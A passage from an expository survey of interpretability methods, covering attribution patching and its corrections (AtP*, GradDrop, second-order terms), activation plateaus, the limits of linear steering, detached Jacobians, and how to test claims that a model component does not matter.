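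The second correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient that flows through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the component above is in a ten-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other eight passes give 0.01 each. GradDrop divides the sum by nine, not ten, because the component's own layer contributes nothing. The result is 0.12, close to the true value of 0.10.

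Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how much computation, including direct tests, each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching components in blocks, and AtP\* missed fewer important components than the plain version. For attention, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop corrected the estimates for a few badly underestimated neurons, but it helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

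These results concern rankings, and Kramár and colleagues did not assess how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. They also say there is "no guarantee" that AtP\* misses nothing, so they added a statistical check. They set aside the components with the highest estimates (1,024 in their examples) and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A standard test then gives an upper limit on the largest missed effect, at a confidence level such as 99%.

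This limit doesn't depend on gradients, so saturation can't distort it. But it assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up and that the measurements are roughly normally distributed. It also applies only to the kinds of prompts the researchers sampled.

### Larger comparisons in 2026

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts. If δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, then

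error = ½δᵀHδ + a remainder of at most L₃‖δ‖³/6

where L₃ limits how fast the second derivatives change along the path from a to a′. The first part takes one more backward pass to compute, so they add it to the estimate. For larger changes, they divide the path into steps and apply the correction at each one.

The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to work out which of two people received something. In the factual task, it has to recall a fact.

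| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on most of the name tasks but hardly helps on the factual task. The researchers also altered the prompts differently. They swapped names in the name tasks but inserted a random token in the factual task, which may be more disruptive.

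The sigmoid shows why a single step can fail. At z = 8, adding the second-order term changes the estimate from −0.003 to −0.020, still far from the true value of −0.88. Taking five steps gives −0.95. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points along the path, gives −0.884 with ten points. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version of this method for finding the important connections between components. However, Zhang and Wang estimate that applying it to each attention head separately takes about 25 days of GPU time per task for an 8-billion-parameter model.

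The second-order term is more useful as a warning that an estimate may be unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide its size by that of the original estimate and treat a ratio above 0.3 as suspicious. For the sigmoid, the ratio is 5. On Pythia 410M, this rule flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half.

One of the components it caught was an attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words. Attribution patching underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while direct patching ranked it 7th. A researcher who tested only the top 20 components from attribution patching would have missed it.

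The bound on the remainder isn't a certificate, because Zhang and Wang estimate L₃ from three points on the path. The estimated bound held in only 82% of cases on GPT-2 and 95% on Gemma 2 2B.

They also argue that corrections like those in AtP\* are incomplete, because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. In their measurements, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. But they didn't include AtP\* in their comparison, because it works with different components.

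Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch some components directly and use the errors in those components' estimates to correct the other estimates. This works because errors on the same prompt often have the same sign, and a component's error tends to recur across prompts. On single prompts, the method reduced the average error on Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26% compared with direct patching alone for the same computing time. When they averaged effects over many factual prompts, it reduced the error by 75% to 79% compared with uncorrected estimates.

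The single-prompt version offers little protection against a rare component whose effect is badly underestimated. It shifts all the untested estimates by the same amount and uses the remaining direct tests on the components with the largest estimates. A saturated component's estimate isn't among the largest, so the component doesn't get tested.

Attribution patching can also fail across a whole model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared its estimates with measured effects in two models that control robots. In one, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is not statistically significant. For one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

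### Flat regions with sharp edges

Other researchers study the remainder by changing activations a little at a time and observing the output. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) proposed that the output should have a "plateau" around each real activation, where small disturbances have little effect.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this with pairs of prompts. They took the activations at the last token after the first layer and moved them in a straight line from one prompt's values to the other's, recording the output at 50 points. When the prompts called for different continuations, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then levelled off. When the prompts were similar, such as two that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", the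 output changed almost linearly.

The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma.

A gradient taken on a plateau has the same weakness as one taken at the flat end of a sigmoid, and recomputing attention weights wouldn't necessarily fix it. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Holding the output of these blocks fixed removed the plateaus, but holding the attention output fixed made little difference. The plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with each layer. The MLP blocks' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and spiked at the edges.

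How far an activation can move before the output changes substantially depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B, and recorded the angle at which this change occurred. In their main example, directions for wealth and gender had more effect than random directions of the same size. An equal mixture of two concept directions required a slightly larger rotation than either one alone, by about 5% according to their fitted formula. Testing with random noise can therefore understate a model's sensitivity to meaningful changes.

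### How far steering is proportional

Steering means adding a multiple m of a fixed direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. A researcher who measures the effect at a small m might expect twice that effect at 2m.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a law in which the log-odds of the intended behavior change in proportion to the amount of steering. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of that behavior. The derivation assumes that the model represents concepts as nearly perpendicular directions that add together. Even if the law holds exactly, the probability doesn't change in proportion to the steering. If the log-odds start at −4 and rise by 2 for each unit of steering, the probability goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%.

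The law holds only over a limited range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) finds that the log-odds are nearly linear in m at first, but that strong steering pushes the activations away from those the model normally produces, and the effect can collapse. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas. The intended trait usually peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the answers became less coherent throughout. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) also finds that the effect in its data is not proportional to steering strength.

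Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, attribute the limited range to flat regions. In their account, a model's layers pull a disturbed activation back toward the nearest region, so steering works when it moves the activation into another region. In Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation at only the first token of the reply into a region associated with refusals, and the model then refused a harmless question about why the sky is blue.

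They also chose a separate strength for each activation so that the edited activation landed in the region for Chinese text. On English web text, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time with this method, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it supports their account, since a fixed strength can move an activation too little to reach the target region or so much that it overshoots.

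### Exact linear equivalents at one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that a matrix calculation can reproduce a language model's output for a given input with a relative error of about one in a million. Golden tested several model families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The method works because many nonlinear steps in these models multiply the input by a factor that depends on the input. In the Swish function, x·σ(x), that factor is σ(x). Golden computes it at the chosen input and then treats it as a constant. He does the same with the attention weights and the factors that rescale activations. The resulting function is linear, and he calls its matrix the detached Jacobian.

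At x = 2 the frozen factor is 0.881, so the linear equivalent of Swish is 0.881x. The table compares this line with the ordinary tangent at the same point.

| Input x | Swish | Linear equivalent from x = 2 | Tangent at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.642 | 2.852 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

Both lines are exact at x = 2, but the linear equivalent ignores how the factor changes with x, so it has the wrong slope and is less accurate than the tangent near that point. Any line through the point is exact there, so exactness at one point is a weak condition. Golden states that the detached Jacobian is valid only at the input where he computed it and that each input needs a new one.

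*How to track your tangent space* (2026) notes that a language model's ordinary Jacobian, too, depends on the surrounding text as well as the weights. A linear equivalent can help researchers study how a model produced one answer, but it can't support a claim about the model's answer to a different prompt.

### Claiming that a component doesn't matter

A developer can't show that an attention head plays no part in a model's refusals of harmful requests just by reporting a near-zero gradient. The head may be irrelevant, but it may also be saturated, or its direct and indirect effects may cancel. Higher derivatives at the same point can't always distinguish these cases. For example, a ReLU unit with an input of −8 outputs 0, and all its derivatives there are zero, but moving the input to 2 raises the output to 2.

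The developer needs to patch the head directly. For a claim about one head, this takes only one extra run for each prompt and replacement value. For a claim about millions of components, a random-subset test like the one for AtP\* is more practical, but it gives only a confidence limit.

Kramár and colleagues found a few components that had a real effect on only one prompt, for example because they responded to one particular name. Averaging over many prompts can hide such a component, so the developer should also check the largest effect on any single prompt.

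Directly patching one component at a time can still miss components that back each other up. If two heads supply the same information and either is enough, replacing one changes nothing, but replacing both may remove the behavior. The developer has to patch both heads together before claiming that neither matters.
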